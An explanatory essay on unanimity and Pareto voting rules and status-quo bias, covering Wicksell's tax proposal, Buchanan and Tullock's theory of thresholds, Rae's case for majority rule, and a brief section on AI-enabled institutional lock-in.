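# Unanimity and Pareto decision rules: do they favour the status quo, and would they lock in the world that advanced AI finds?

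## What a unanimity rule does and why the default matters

Under a unanimity rule, a group adopts a change only if every member agrees to it. Many criminal juries, some partnerships and some international bodies work this way. A Pareto rule permits a change only if it leaves nobody worse off. Both rules protect people from decisions that others would make at their expense. Both also leave a default in place whenever somebody objects, and critics complain that this favours whoever the default already suits. The dispute developed in the theory of taxation and constitutions and now extends to proposals for governing advanced AI.

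In *Political Argument*, the political theorist Brian Barry (1965) imagines five strangers in a railway compartment. In the version Christiano (1990) gives in *Political Equality*, some want to smoke and others want nobody to, and they must choose between allowing smoking and banning it. Suppose that the railway has put up no sign, and that three want to smoke and two want a ban. A majority vote would allow smoking, three to two.

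Under a unanimity rule, permitting smoking takes all five votes, and so does forbidding it. With three smokers and two others, neither proposal passes, but the air will still be either smoky or clear. Rae (1975) argued more generally in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that a group that requires unanimity for every outcome risks refusing both to change a policy and to keep it.

The five therefore need a default for when they fail to agree. Under "smoking, unless all agree to stop", a single smoker defeats four objectors, while under "no smoking, unless all agree to allow it", a single objector defeats four smokers. Changing the default reverses the result even when the passengers, their wishes and the voting rule stay the same. Barry concluded that where there is no ground for a presumption either way, people should abide by a simple majority (quoted in Goodin and List, 2003, *Special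 Majorities Rationalized*).

### Status quo, default and baseline

The *default* is what happens if no agreement is reached, and the *status quo* is the arrangement in force now. The two are often the same, but Goodin and List point out that any option could serve as the default, including one that nobody votes for. Suppose the passengers are sitting in clean air under a no-smoking rule that lapses at the next border. The status quo is clean air, but the default after the border is smoke, so the smokers can get their way by delaying agreement until the train crosses.

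An example from the economist James Buchanan (1975), in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, shows how much the difference between the status quo and the default can matter. Two people, A and B, would end up with ten and two units of goods if they fought over everything. They make peace instead and agree on rights that give A fifteen units and B seven. Years later, A comes to think that a return to fighting would leave each of them with six. A may then freely accept a new division of thirteen to nine, which is two units worse for A than the status quo but better than what A fears will follow without a new agreement. So a rule that needs both signatures can still shift wealth from the richer party to the poorer, provided that the richer party's prospects without a deal have worsened. The effects of a default can also change during negotiations, as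 when weapons technology advances during arms-control talks.

A third term, *baseline*, means the situation a person compares against when counting gains and losses. Someone who takes clean air as the baseline will say that lighting a cigarette harms two passengers, while someone who takes smoke as the baseline will say that a ban harms three.

The choice of baseline has large consequences beyond the carriage example. Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, examines the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view that a law is legitimate only if every reasonable person could prefer it to having no law on the matter. If the baseline is an existing system of property with little taxation, a tax that pays for welfare makes the rich worse off, and one reasonable objector is enough to stop it. If the baseline is having no enforced property rights, then property, taxes and welfare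 can be treated as a single package, which even the rich may prefer to nothing. Libertarians can reply that each additional piece of coercion needs its own justification. Lister regards how broadly to bundle policies as an open problem for the whole approach, and it is hard to see how the unanimity requirement itself could settle it, since people disagree about the bundling too.

### Pareto improvements and the Pareto set

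A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, measured from a stated baseline. Money makes such changes easier to find. Suppose the two non-smokers would pay up to ten pounds between them for clean air, while the three smokers value smoking at six pounds in all. If smoking is the default, the non-smokers can pay the smokers eight pounds to stop, which leaves all five better off if the payment is suitably shared out. If clean air is the default, the smokers cannot offer enough to change it. The passengers breathe clean air in both cases, but the non-smokers pay eight pounds for it when smoking is the default.

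In "The Rule of Unanimity", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) use a factory chimney to make the case for compensation. They argue that if smoke really harms the neighbours, everyone could accept some scheme that taxes the neighbours to subsidise the factory's smoke-abatement equipment. If no such scheme is possible, bargaining costs aside, they call the harm "only apparent and not real". The neighbours pay in this example because it starts with a factory that is already smoking. The test also depends on what the neighbours can afford. Poor neighbours with bad lungs might be unable to raise the money, and their harm would then not count as real.

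The *Pareto set* contains all arrangements from which no Pareto improvement is possible. If the passengers have no money to trade with, both smoke and clean air belong to it, because moving from either to the other hurts somebody. Clean air with the window jammed open in January, when all five are cold, does not belong to it.

Adding people to a group moves the size of this set and the number of improvements open to the group in opposite directions, though the two are easy to confuse. Lister reproduces an example of Gaus's that shows this. Four people rank four possible laws, A to D, against a default of no law. Alf's order is A, B, C, no law, D. Betty's is B, A, D, no law, C. Charlie's is C, A, B, D, no law, and Doris's is D, A, B, no law, C. The table adds them one at a time, followed by a fifth person who prefers no law to any of the four laws.

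| Who must agree | Pareto set | Pareto improvements on "no law" |
|---|---|---|
| Alf | A | A, B, C |
| Alf and Betty | A, B | A, B |
| Alf, Betty and Charlie | A, B, C | A, B |
| All four | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| All four and the newcomer | A, B, C, D, no law | none |

So long as nobody is exactly indifferent between two options, adding a member may enlarge the Pareto set, the options where the group can get stuck, and may remove improvements on the status quo that everyone would accept. It can never do the reverse. The order of proposals also matters. The original four could all agree to move from no law to either A or B, but once they have adopted A, Betty cannot get them to B because Alf will object. Gaus accepts this and leaves the choice between A and B to some other reasonable procedure, such as a vote.

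### Saying yes and losing nothing

A unanimity rule requires everyone to agree to a change, while a Pareto test requires only that an observer find that nobody loses. Buchanan and Tullock connect the two by defining "better off" through what people voluntarily choose, so only unanimous consent can show for certain that a change is an improvement. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, explain that Buchanan wanted the losers to actually be compensated, whereas other economists were content to show that the winners *could* have compensated them. One of his reasons was that an outside expert can only guess at other people's preferences, and seeking their agreement tests the guess.

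In practice, the vote can block a change that passes the test, or pass one that fails it. Suppose the non-smokers offer eight pounds, and one smoker who would be glad of a share votes no in the hope of twelve. The vote then blocks a change that an observer would pass. The same happens when a passenger refuses out of spite, on principle, or because they misunderstand the deal. Now suppose that all five agree to smoking, including an asthmatic who does not like to make a fuss. The vote passes a change that an observer who counts health would stop. The vote also leaves out anyone without a seat in the compartment, such as the family who will board at the next station. Munger and Vanberg note that Buchanan's theory avoids this problem by counting everyone affected as a party to the bargain. Few actual votes include everyone affected.

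Neither method is clearly safer. A unanimous vote lets any person extort the others by threatening to block a proposal, and a Pareto test lets the observer decide what other people's interests are.

### The charge and the defence

Critics charge that a unanimity rule is not neutral between change and no change. Goodin and List express this arithmetically, counting each vote for a change as +1 and each vote against as −1. With five voters, unanimity adopts the change only when the total is 5. If four favour the change and one opposes it, the total is 3 and the default stands. If every vote is reversed, the total is −3 and the default still stands. A rule that treated the options alike would have reversed its result too. Simple majority rule does this, and the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats two options alike and lets a single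 changed vote break a tie.

Requiring five votes for *either* option would treat the two equally again, but then a vote of four to one would decide nothing. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give a minority a veto, treat the options equally and always reach a decision when one side has more votes than the other. For decisions that cannot stay open, they suggest handing them to judges or to lower levels of government. In the carriage, that would mean calling the guard to decide.

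Munger and Vanberg separate this complaint about options from a complaint about people, which is that those who like the status quo gain the power to impose it on everyone else. Christiano considers the reply that the rule names nobody and could help anyone, depending on what they prefer. He answers that people take part in politics as proposers as well as voters, and that a rule favouring the default treats would-be proposers worse. The reply that the rule could help anyone has some force when people choose a rule before they know where they will stand, but much less in a compartment where everyone can see who has cigarettes. In Rae's example, a right of veto entitles the owner of twenty-seven fur coats to keep them all while someone else's sick child goes unfed.

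The defence is that unanimity is the only rule under which no member of the group is overruled by the others. Buchanan and Tullock describe a driller who shares an oil pool with many competitors. He wants collective limits on drilling, because everyone's wells drain the same oil, but he has better equipment than most and the majority will set quotas that suit the majority. Under majority rule he belongs to a minority "forced to accede to actions which they cannot prevent", with no claim to compensation. Economists call that kind of uncompensated harm an externality when a factory causes it, and Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to call it something else when voters do. (They still accept smaller majorities for many ordinary decisions, because full agreement takes so much bargaining.)

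The defence works if only a decision can overrule a person, because under unanimity no decision passes over anyone's objection. But people might also count as overruled when they live under an arrangement they never accepted. In that case, a non-smoker in a carriage where smoking is the default is overruled as much as any outvoted minority. Rae takes this second view and concludes that government by consent of all is logically impossible.

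Buchanan's answer was that "we start from here". Any reform has to begin from the existing rules, and he denied that saying so amounts to praising them. But reforms by majority vote also begin from the existing rules, so this cannot by itself justify giving each beneficiary of those rules a veto. The foreword to Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* reports that early reviewers thought the book's stress on unanimity conservative, and replies that the book inspired many studies of alternatives to majority rule. That reply addresses the book's influence but not whether a unanimity rule is conservative. Munger and Vanberg argue more persuasively that anyone who wants to override an objector needs some standard, independent of agreement, for calling the status quo illegitimate, and that people disagree about that standard as much as about anything else.

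### When an arrangement might never end

For most of history, a bias towards the status quo has done limited harm because no status quo lasted. *Lock-in* means reaching a state of affairs that is very likely to persist for a very long time. In the carriage example, it would be a ventilation system that someone can set only once, before a journey that never ends. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research group Forethought, dates lock-in to the moment when some important feature of the future goes from having many possible outcomes to having only a few likely ones.

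In the report, Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. Institutions drift today partly because their human staff have their own aims and eventually die. An institution run by AI could store its goals with digital error correction, keep copies in many places, and settle doubtful cases by restarting a system in its original state and asking what it would do. Forethought expects that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The argument assumes that people first learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, and Forethought does not claim that anyone would want to build such an institution. Its goals could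 be admirable, such as keeping decisions democratic.

In Buchanan's two-person example, A gave up two units because A had begun to doubt that the old division would hold. Buchanan adds that in a larger society, where a state enforces the division, A will concede nothing while A trusts that the state can and will keep enforcing it. Police officers and soldiers can become unwilling to do so, but machines built to always enforce the division would remove A's reason to bargain. A unanimity rule would then keep the division at fifteen to seven for as long as the machines ran.

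Requiring everyone's consent could also help prevent permanence, since anyone could refuse to let a rival's values become fixed. But this would work only if the default left the future open. If the default were itself becoming permanent, one person could let that happen by refusing to agree to a change.

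## Wicksell's proposal that taxes need nearly everyone's consent

Buchanan took his unanimity rule from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell (1851–1926), who proposed it in 1896 as a way for parliaments to approve taxes. Wicksell was not a conservative. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas 2023) describes how he campaigned for contraception, free schools and universal suffrage, and was imprisoned for two months for offending Christian beliefs in a public talk in 1908.

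Most Swedish adults could not vote for parliament in 1896, because women had no vote and men needed a minimum of income or property. Wicksell complained that the wealthy had more than their share of influence in "the whole legislative and tax approval machinery", but he also feared that parliamentary majorities could become tyrannical. Blankart (1998), in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?*, explains that Wicksell wanted to combine a unanimity rule with votes for everyone and proportional representation. Blankart considers this radical for its time because it would have helped to shift taxes from the poor to the rich.

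Wicksell thought it "a blatant injustice" to force people to pay for an activity that does nothing for them or even works against them (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). According to Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, he also objected that the public finance theory of his day imagined a benevolent planner who already knew what citizens wanted, when the real difficulty was to find out. Wicksell opens his essay, *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (English translation 1958), by admitting that the principle is not really new, since it is the old idea that people should pay for public services according to the benefit they get from them. But he offered a method for achieving "such measure of justice as can be attained".

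### How a project gets its tax

Under Wicksell's method, parliament always votes on spending together with the tax that will pay for it. If a member proposes a harbour and a tax to fund it, other members can propose the same harbour with the cost shared out differently, and parliament looks for a version that nearly everyone will accept. If it finds none, the default is no harbour and no new tax.

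Voting on a tax together with the spending it funds lets members weigh what they would get against what they would pay. The Fraser Institute's *The Individualistic Approach to Fiscal Policy* points out that people usually say no when asked whether they want to pay a tax, but may well say yes to a petrol tax that pays for roads.

Suppose a harbour costs 90 and only three people pay tax. The harbour is worth 60 to Anna, 40 to Bertil and 20 to Clara, or 120 in total. The table shows three ways to share the cost.

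| Tax on Anna, Bertil, Clara | Gain to Anna, Bertil, Clara | Does everyone gain? |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 30, 10, −10 | No, Clara loses 10 |
| 45, 30, 15 | 15, 10, 5 | Yes |
| 55, 35, 0 | 5, 5, 20 | Yes |

Equal shares would fail under Wicksell's rule because Clara would pay more than the harbour is worth to her, though a majority vote would approve them by two to one. Wicksell would have parliament keep looking for a division that passes, such as 45, 30 and 15. At each vote, taxpayers judge for themselves what the benefit is worth. Johnson (2006), in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, quotes Wicksell's remark that nobody can complain of getting a benefit "which he himself considers" at least as great as the price.

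Now suppose the harbour is worth only 40, 30 and 10 to the three taxpayers. The total is 80, so any set of taxes that raises 90 must charge at least one of them more than the harbour is worth to that person. No version can pass, and none should, because the harbour costs more than it is worth. Wicksell argued that if a project is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost will suit everybody. He therefore took parliament's failure to find one as the "sole possible" proof that the project is not worth the sacrifice.

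The test works only if everyone who pays also has a vote. If Clara has none, Anna and Bertil can agree unanimously to build this second harbour, with taxes of 35 for Anna, 20 for Bertil and 35 for Clara. Anna gains 5 and Bertil gains 10, while Clara loses 25. The rule protects the two voters from each other, but it doesn't protect Clara from being taxed for a harbour that costs more than it is worth. Wicksell's tax plan therefore depended on the wider franchise he demanded.

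Wicksell thought it "highly probable" that under his method the state would take over many activities that only private groups could undertake at the time. He believed people fought useful public institutions because they feared getting a bill they had never accepted. In the example, Clara opposes the harbour at a tax of 30 and supports it at 15, so giving her a veto over her bill makes the harbour easier to build. This is a good reason to doubt that a right of veto must mean less government, but only for projects that are worth more than they cost and whose cost parliament can divide finely enough.

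### Stopping short of full unanimity

Wicksell required only "approximate unanimity", which he illustrated with the fractions three-quarters and seven-eighths, according to Wagner's *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*. Filoso's list also includes five-eighths, which stretches the term. In a parliament of 100 members, 13 can block a proposal under a seven-eighths rule, 26 under three-quarters and 38 under five-eighths.

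Wicksell accepted less than full unanimity for a practical reason. A member with a veto can hold out for a higher price, like the smoker who refused eight pounds in the hope of twelve. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with a veto among the political injustices that worried Wicksell, alongside domination by the rich and by chance majorities. Wagner adds that full unanimity would make bargaining so complicated that some worthwhile projects would fail. A somewhat lower threshold loses fewer of them.

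With this concession, a large majority can again make other people pay. Suppose that 100 members of parliament each represent one taxpayer, and that a project costing 880 is worth 8 to each taxpayer, or 800 in all. The project fails under full unanimity. Under a seven-eighths rule, 88 members can vote to pay 7 each and charge the other twelve 22 each, which raises exactly 880. The 88 gain 1 each, the twelve lose 14 each, and the country is 80 worse off. Wicksell accepted some risk of this kind so that parliament could get things done. Buchanan and Tullock later used the same trade-off to build a general theory of how large a majority to require.

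Proportional representation is another reason why a nearly unanimous vote in parliament may not show that nearly all taxpayers consent. Wicksell hoped that it would make parliament a miniature of the Swedish population, so that near-agreement among members would mean near-agreement among citizens. But a party's voters may disagree about a harbour even when their representative votes for it. Wicksell wrote of shares of the cost that a person "or his interest group" had accepted through a representative, which is weaker consent than a person's own.

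### Why people might hide what a project is worth to them

Clara has a reason to understate what the harbour is worth to her. If the state asked for donations, she could give nothing and still use the harbour, and Anna and Bertil could reason the same way. Filoso says that Wicksell saw this problem and criticised an earlier Italian theorist, Mazzola, for describing an ideal balance between public services and payments with no mechanism for reaching it.

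Wicksell's reply was to make payment part of the collective decision, so that Clara cannot refuse to pay and still count on having a harbour. If a proposal passes, the state collects the tax by force. If it fails, nobody gets a harbour. If parliament made a single final offer, Clara would do best to vote honestly, accepting any tax below 20 and rejecting any above it. A false "no" to a tax of 15 could only lose her the 5 she stood to gain.

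But Wicksell's parliament considers many offers, because it must find one that suits everybody, so Clara can reject a tax of 15 in the hope of paying nothing. Suppose parliament sets taxes in proportion to what people say the harbour is worth to them. If Clara claims a value of 10 while the others tell the truth, her tax falls from 15 to about 8. If all three claim half the true value, the stated total is only 60 and parliament rejects a harbour that is worth 120. Because taxpayers may be bluffing, a failure to agree does not prove, as Wicksell thought it did, that a project is worth less than it costs.

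Lowering the threshold to seven-eighths weakens a lone bluffer in a large parliament, since the others can pass the tax without that member's vote. But they may then tax someone who was not bluffing, because nobody can tell from the vote whether an objection is sincere.

Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl put the idea into mathematical form in 1919. In his version, each citizen pays a personal price equal to the benefit they get from the last unit of a public service, and the prices add up to the cost of that unit. This defines the goal exactly, but the government can set the right prices only if people reveal their true benefits. In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson showed that an efficient outcome exists for public goods, but that everyone has an incentive to understate their willingness to pay.

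Later economists found charges that remove the incentive to lie. These are the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, after the three economists who developed them. In one version, each taxpayer pays only the part of the cost that the *other* taxpayers' stated values leave uncovered:

- Bertil and Clara together value the first harbour at 60, so Anna pays the remaining 30.
- Anna and Clara together value it at 80, so Bertil pays 10.
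- Anna and Bertil together value it at 100, which is more than it costs, so Clara pays nothing.

Lying does not help anyone, because each person's bill depends only on what the others say. A false statement can change only whether the harbour goes ahead, and all three gain from it at these prices, so none wants to stop it. But the bills add up to 40 and the harbour costs 90, so somebody else, who has not consented, would have to provide the missing 50.

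Different numbers would sometimes avoid the shortfall, but no general rule can always avoid it. Filoso cites a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that no rule for public goods can always be efficient, balance its budget and give people no reason to lie, all at once. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result for trade between one buyer and one seller. If each can walk away and neither knows what the goods are worth to the other, no mechanism guarantees every worthwhile sale without outside money. Wicksell's method balances the budget and secures nearly everyone's consent, so it must sometimes fail to fund a project that is worth its cost. His claim that people can always agree on a good project holds only where they are honest or already know how much the others value it.

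### Old taxes, debts and unjust fortunes

The method is simplest for a new project, where parliament can start from no harbour and no tax. But every parliament also inherits taxes, pensions and debts from earlier votes. If an old tax stays in force until nearly everyone agrees to end it, the people who profit from it can keep it for ever, however few voters originally approved it. If old commitments lapse unless nearly everyone renews them, a small minority can stop the interest payments on money that citizens lent in good faith. Blankart's radical reading is more limited if old taxes stay in force by default, because a poor majority that had just gained the vote and a right of veto could refuse new taxes that did nothing for it, but could not use a unanimity rule to repeal the old ones.

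Thomas reports that Wicksell favoured taxing people according to their ability to pay, rather than by the benefit principle, for services that clearly benefit most citizens.

Wicksell's most important limit on the rule was that he thought taxes could be just only if the existing distribution of property was just. Filoso quotes his reason, that it would be "absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole".

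Wicksell needed this condition because a result that everybody freely accepted can still be unjust if ownership is unjust. Suppose that a village school costs 90. The parents are poor tenants who could pay at most 50 between them, and the landlord, who educates his own children privately, would pay nothing. No tax passes, and by Wicksell's test the school is not worth its cost. If the tenants had owned the land, they might have been willing to pay 120 for the same school. As with the poor neighbours of the smoking factory, the outcome depends on what people can afford.

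Wicksell proposed to correct the starting point by other means. Thomas describes Wicksell's plan for near-confiscatory inheritance taxes, which he hoped would give people more equal opportunities. Filoso reports that Wicksell also proposed land reform, because he regarded income from land rent as an illegitimate form of power. These measures had to come from outside the consent procedure, because a self-interested landlord would veto any transfer to the tenants unless the others compensated him, as Britain compensated its slave owners in the 1830s.

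So Wicksell needed an unjust society to overrule its wealthy members before promising never again to tax people without their consent. Filoso concludes that he never resolved this conflict. One difficulty is that people disagree about which fortunes are unjust, so they need a procedure other than unanimity to decide. Another is knowing when the correction is finished. Inheritance creates new inequalities in each generation, and a government with a permanent power to correct them could always tax without consent.

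### Buchanan and Musgrave read the same essay

The essay reached English-speaking economists through Richard Musgrave and Buchanan. Musgrave, who had read it in German, and Alan Peacock edited the 1958 collection in which it appeared, and Buchanan translated it. Buchanan liked to tell how he had found the book by chance in a Chicago library in 1948, although the Fraser Institute notes that historians dispute some of the details. Johnson writes that Musgrave and Buchanan both considered the essay original and saw a need to study the rules by which societies decide, but that scholars generally regard their views of Wicksell as "radically different".

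Musgrave still wanted a just distribution but gave up on getting everyone's consent to it. In his 1959 book *The Theory of Public Finance* he split the government's budget into three branches. The distribution branch compels people to pay taxes according to their means and gives the money to those who have too little. The allocation branch then provides public services by Wicksell's method, taxing people in line with the benefits they receive. (The third branch looks after employment and prices.) In the village, the state would first tax the landlord and give money to the tenants, who could then afford to vote for a school.

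Buchanan kept the requirement of consent but applied it earlier, to the constitution. He wanted unanimous agreement on the voting procedures, tax principles and borrowing limits under which later majorities would work. People who do not know whether they will be landlords or tenants in twenty years might all accept a rule that pays for schools out of general taxes. Those who became landlords would have agreed to the rule, even if they later disliked their tax bills.

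Each solution brings back something Wicksell wanted to avoid. Musgrave's distribution branch needs somebody to decide what distribution is fair and impose it, which looks a lot like the benevolent planner. Buchanan's constitution needs people who are unsure of their own future, but a landlord with a large estate and healthy sons is fairly sure of his. If he knows what his position will be, he can refuse the school clause for the same reason he would have refused the school.

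Filoso says that Musgrave gave up unanimity and Buchanan gave up the requirement of a just starting point. This is a fair summary of their systems, but it slightly oversimplifies Buchanan's own views. Thomas notes that Buchanan defended inheritance taxes on grounds similar to Wicksell's, and because people waste effort competing for inheritances.

Musgrave seems closer to Wicksell on the purpose of the rule. Johnson (2010), in *Wicksell's Social Philosophy and his Unanimity Rule*, went through Wicksell's pamphlets, newspaper articles and lectures and concluded that he saw unanimity as a practical means to social justice, not merely to efficiency. Buchanan has the better case on what the vote was meant to decide. Johnson (2006) says Wicksell mainly wanted to show how to finance public spending once somebody had settled the mix of public and private activity. That is hard to reconcile with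 Wicksell's statement that a project should be rejected if nobody can find a tax for it that everyone accepts. He evidently meant the vote to help decide what the state should do as well as who should pay.

Buchanan's reading has had more influence in economics. Johnson (2005), in *Wicksell's Unanimity Rule*, traced its dominance through citations, which don't show whether the reading is accurate. In Scandinavia, Wicksell has a reputation as a forefather of the modern Swedish welfare state, according to *Wicksell and the Scandinavian and public choice traditions*.

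Some US states have adopted Wicksell's high threshold without most of the rest of his proposal. Filoso counts sixteen that require a supermajority to raise taxes, including two-thirds in California and three-quarters in Arkansas. These thresholds apply only to revenue, so legislators do not vote on a tax and the service it pays for as one package, and no rule requires a just distribution of property beforehand. Where a simple majority can cut a tax but only two-thirds can restore it, a party that wins one election can make a cut that its opponents need a landslide to reverse. Wicksell designed his rule to stop such temporary majorities from imposing their will on everyone else.

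## Buchanan and Tullock on how large a majority to require

Wicksell gave only illustrative fractions for his near-unanimous vote. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock tried to work out how large a majority a group should require. They asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which later votes they would win. Their answer was usually less than unanimity, though they still regarded unanimity as the ideal and majority rule as an expedient.

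### A hundred farmers and their roads

The chapter *Simple Majority Voting* describes a township of a hundred similar farms. Each farmer reaches the main highway by a local road that only four or five farmers use. Any farmer can ask the township to repair a road. If a majority agrees, all hundred pay for the repair through the property tax.

If the farmers voted on each road separately and thought only of their own interests, about ninety-five of them would vote against each request, and the township would never repair any roads. So they trade votes, a practice called logrolling.

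Suppose there are twenty roads with five farmers on each. Repairing a road costs £100, or £1 in tax for each of the 100 farmers, and is worth £12 to each of the five who use it. The repair is wasteful because its benefits total only £60. But the 55 farmers on eleven of the roads can agree to vote for one another's repairs. Each of them pays £11 in tax and gets a repair worth £12. The other 45 pay the same tax and get nothing. In total, the majority gains £55 and the minority loses £495.

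Such a majority may not last. Buchanan and Tullock point out that a minority of 49 could win over two members of a majority of 51 by promising them excellent roads, and that the new majority would be just as fragile. They expect the farmers to end up in many overlapping deals, so that the township repairs every road too well and each farmer would pay £20 for a repair worth £12. All the farmers would do better if they judged every road by the standard they wanted for their own, but then any one of them could gain by voting against all repairs except those to their own road.

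A higher threshold would stop this waste. If the township required 61 votes, a deal would have to include thirteen roads to pass. Each member of the deal would then pay £13 for a repair worth £12, so nobody would join.

Vote-trading can also give a minority some protection under majority rule, as long as other people need its votes. In a referendum, a majority that hardly cares can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might win a national referendum, but it could never pass Congress, because Southern members would offer their votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat it.

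### Two costs that move in opposite directions

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock treat the choice of a threshold as a problem of minimising costs. Suppose that *k* of a group's *N* members must agree before it acts. *External costs*, C(k), are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against that person's will. *Decision costs*, D(k), are the time and effort, including bargaining, that the person expects to put into reaching agreement.

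External costs are highest when *k* is 1, because then anyone can act for the whole group. A resident could order repairs to their own street and charge the town for them. These costs fall as *k* rises, since a decision that needs more supporters is less likely to go against any given person. They reach zero when *k* equals *N*, because a self-interested person will not agree to a loss without compensation.

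Decision costs rise with *k*, slowly at first and then steeply. If a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100, its supporters can turn to another farmer when one asks too much, but if it needs all 100, each farmer can hold out for the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock count the value of deals that never happen among these costs, and suggest that under unanimity the cost of bargaining in a large group might approach infinity.

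Requiring even a few votes short of unanimity weakens holdouts a good deal. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of American towns where the owners of 20 per cent of nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. A stubborn owner offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because the neighbours may not join the protest.

The best threshold is the value of *k* that makes C(k) + D(k) smallest. The table uses invented costs for one person in a group of 100. The last two columns show the total when external costs are half as large and five times as large.

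| Votes required | C | D | C + D | Total at half the stakes | Total at five times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 45 | 450 |
| 26 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 36 | 306 |
| 51 | 36 | 12 | 48 | **30** | 192 |
| 67 | 22 | 20 | **42** | 31 | 130 |
| 80 | 12 | 34 | 46 | 40 | 94 |
| 90 | 6 | 60 | 66 | 63 | **90** |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Of the thresholds in the table, 67 is best at the original stakes. The best threshold falls to 51 when the stakes are halved and rises to 90 when they are five times as high. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when the stakes are more than 23 times as high as the original. The table probably exaggerates how far the best threshold moves, because people also bargain harder when they have more to lose.

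Buchanan and Tullock likewise argue that the threshold a person wants depends on the stakes. A person will want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and will accept a lower threshold for schools, fire safety and clearing the pools where mosquitoes breed. People can also choose not to act collectively at all. Suppose leaving the roads to private arrangements would cost each farmer 60. At the original stakes, public repairs would then be worth having with a threshold of 51, 67 or 80, but not 26 or 90. How much government a person wants therefore depends partly on the voting rule.

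Nothing in this model makes 51 votes special, and Buchanan and Tullock thought 51 per cent was not much better than 49. In practice, however, a threshold of half or less lets two opposing groups win on the same issue, as Rae (1969) notes in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*. Forty-nine farmers could vote to widen a road while another forty-nine voted to close it. Rae adds that low thresholds work well where decisions do not conflict. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can require the court to hear a case, and hearing one case does not prevent it from hearing another.

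### Unanimity about the rules

A group that votes on its voting rule needs a rule for that vote, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock stop the regress by assuming that everyone must agree on the constitution. The farmers might then agree unanimously that 67 votes should be enough for road repairs, although each expects to be outvoted now and then. So the theory gives each person a veto over the rules but, in most cases, not over ordinary decisions.

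Such an agreement depends on the same uncertainty that might lead future landlords and tenants to accept one rule for funding schools. Buchanan and Tullock compare constitution-makers to card players who settle the rules before the deal. Munger and Vanberg report that Buchanan believed real constitutions could come close to this if people expected the rules to last, since few can foresee how a rule will affect them over many decades.

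Experiments give this part of the theory some support. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Grüner, Possajennikov and Hoffmann (2017) asked participants to choose a voting rule for a public project. Participants knew how gains and losses might be spread across the group but not what they themselves would gain or lose. They proposed more extreme thresholds when the possible gains and losses were more lopsided, as the theory predicts.

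The assumption of uncertainty can fail, as it does for the landlord who is fairly sure of his future. Suppose that the 55 farmers on eleven of the roads all belong to one church and always vote together. They know that majority rule will serve them well, so they will veto any constitution that requires more than 55 votes. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society with sharp class, racial or religious divisions that give one group a lasting advantage. They say that such a group would never agree, on purely economic grounds, to give the others an equal part in government. They add that this exception is narrow, because coalitions do not last where people can move between groups.

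In their chapter on decision costs, Buchanan and Tullock also argue that people in divided societies fear one another too much to accept a low threshold and find agreement too difficult under a high one. They conclude that these societies should decide fewer things collectively. But if one group already owns most of the land, leaving more to private choice lets that group decide more.

### Rae's case for simple majority

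Rae (1969) asked how often a voter would fail to get their way, either because the group blocks a change they want or because it imposes one they oppose. If five people are each equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, there are 32 equally likely patterns of votes. The table counts the patterns in which a given voter loses.

| Votes required | Wanted change blocked | Unwanted change imposed | Total out of 32 | Chance of losing |
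|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 47% |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 38% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 31% |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 38% |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 47% |

The voter loses 31% of the time under simple majority, where three votes are enough, and 47% of the time under unanimity. If only imposed changes count as losses, the figures are 16% and 0%, and unanimity is best. Rae disagrees with Buchanan and Tullock about whether a blocked change counts as a loss.

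Majority rule does best in Rae's model because it disappoints the fewest people. If *y* people out of *N* favour a proposal, passing it disappoints *N* − *y* people and blocking it disappoints *y*, so passing it disappoints fewer people whenever more than half are in favour. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the only rule with this advantage. Buchanan and Tullock had partly anticipated the result. Rae cites a passage in which they suggest that simple majority would tend to have the lowest costs, in conditions that look much like those of his model.

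Rae's result assumes that an unwanted change is exactly as bad as a wanted change that is blocked. He remarks that a conservative would probably give more weight to unwanted change. Suppose an unwanted change is *w* times as bad. With five voters, the best threshold is three votes if *w* is below 1.5, four if *w* is between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity if *w* is above 4. In a group of *N* people, unanimity is best only if *w* is more than *N* − 1. The hundred farmers should therefore insist on it only if an unwanted change is more than 99 times as bad as a blocked one, which could be true of a vote to execute somebody but isn't true of road repairs.

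When a holdout blocks a repair that everyone would gain from, Buchanan and Tullock count the loss as a decision cost. But suppose 99 farmers want a bridge and one riverside farmer, who would really be worse off with it, refuses every payment they can afford. Buchanan and Tullock would say that no worthwhile deal existed, while Rae would count 99 disappointed people against one.

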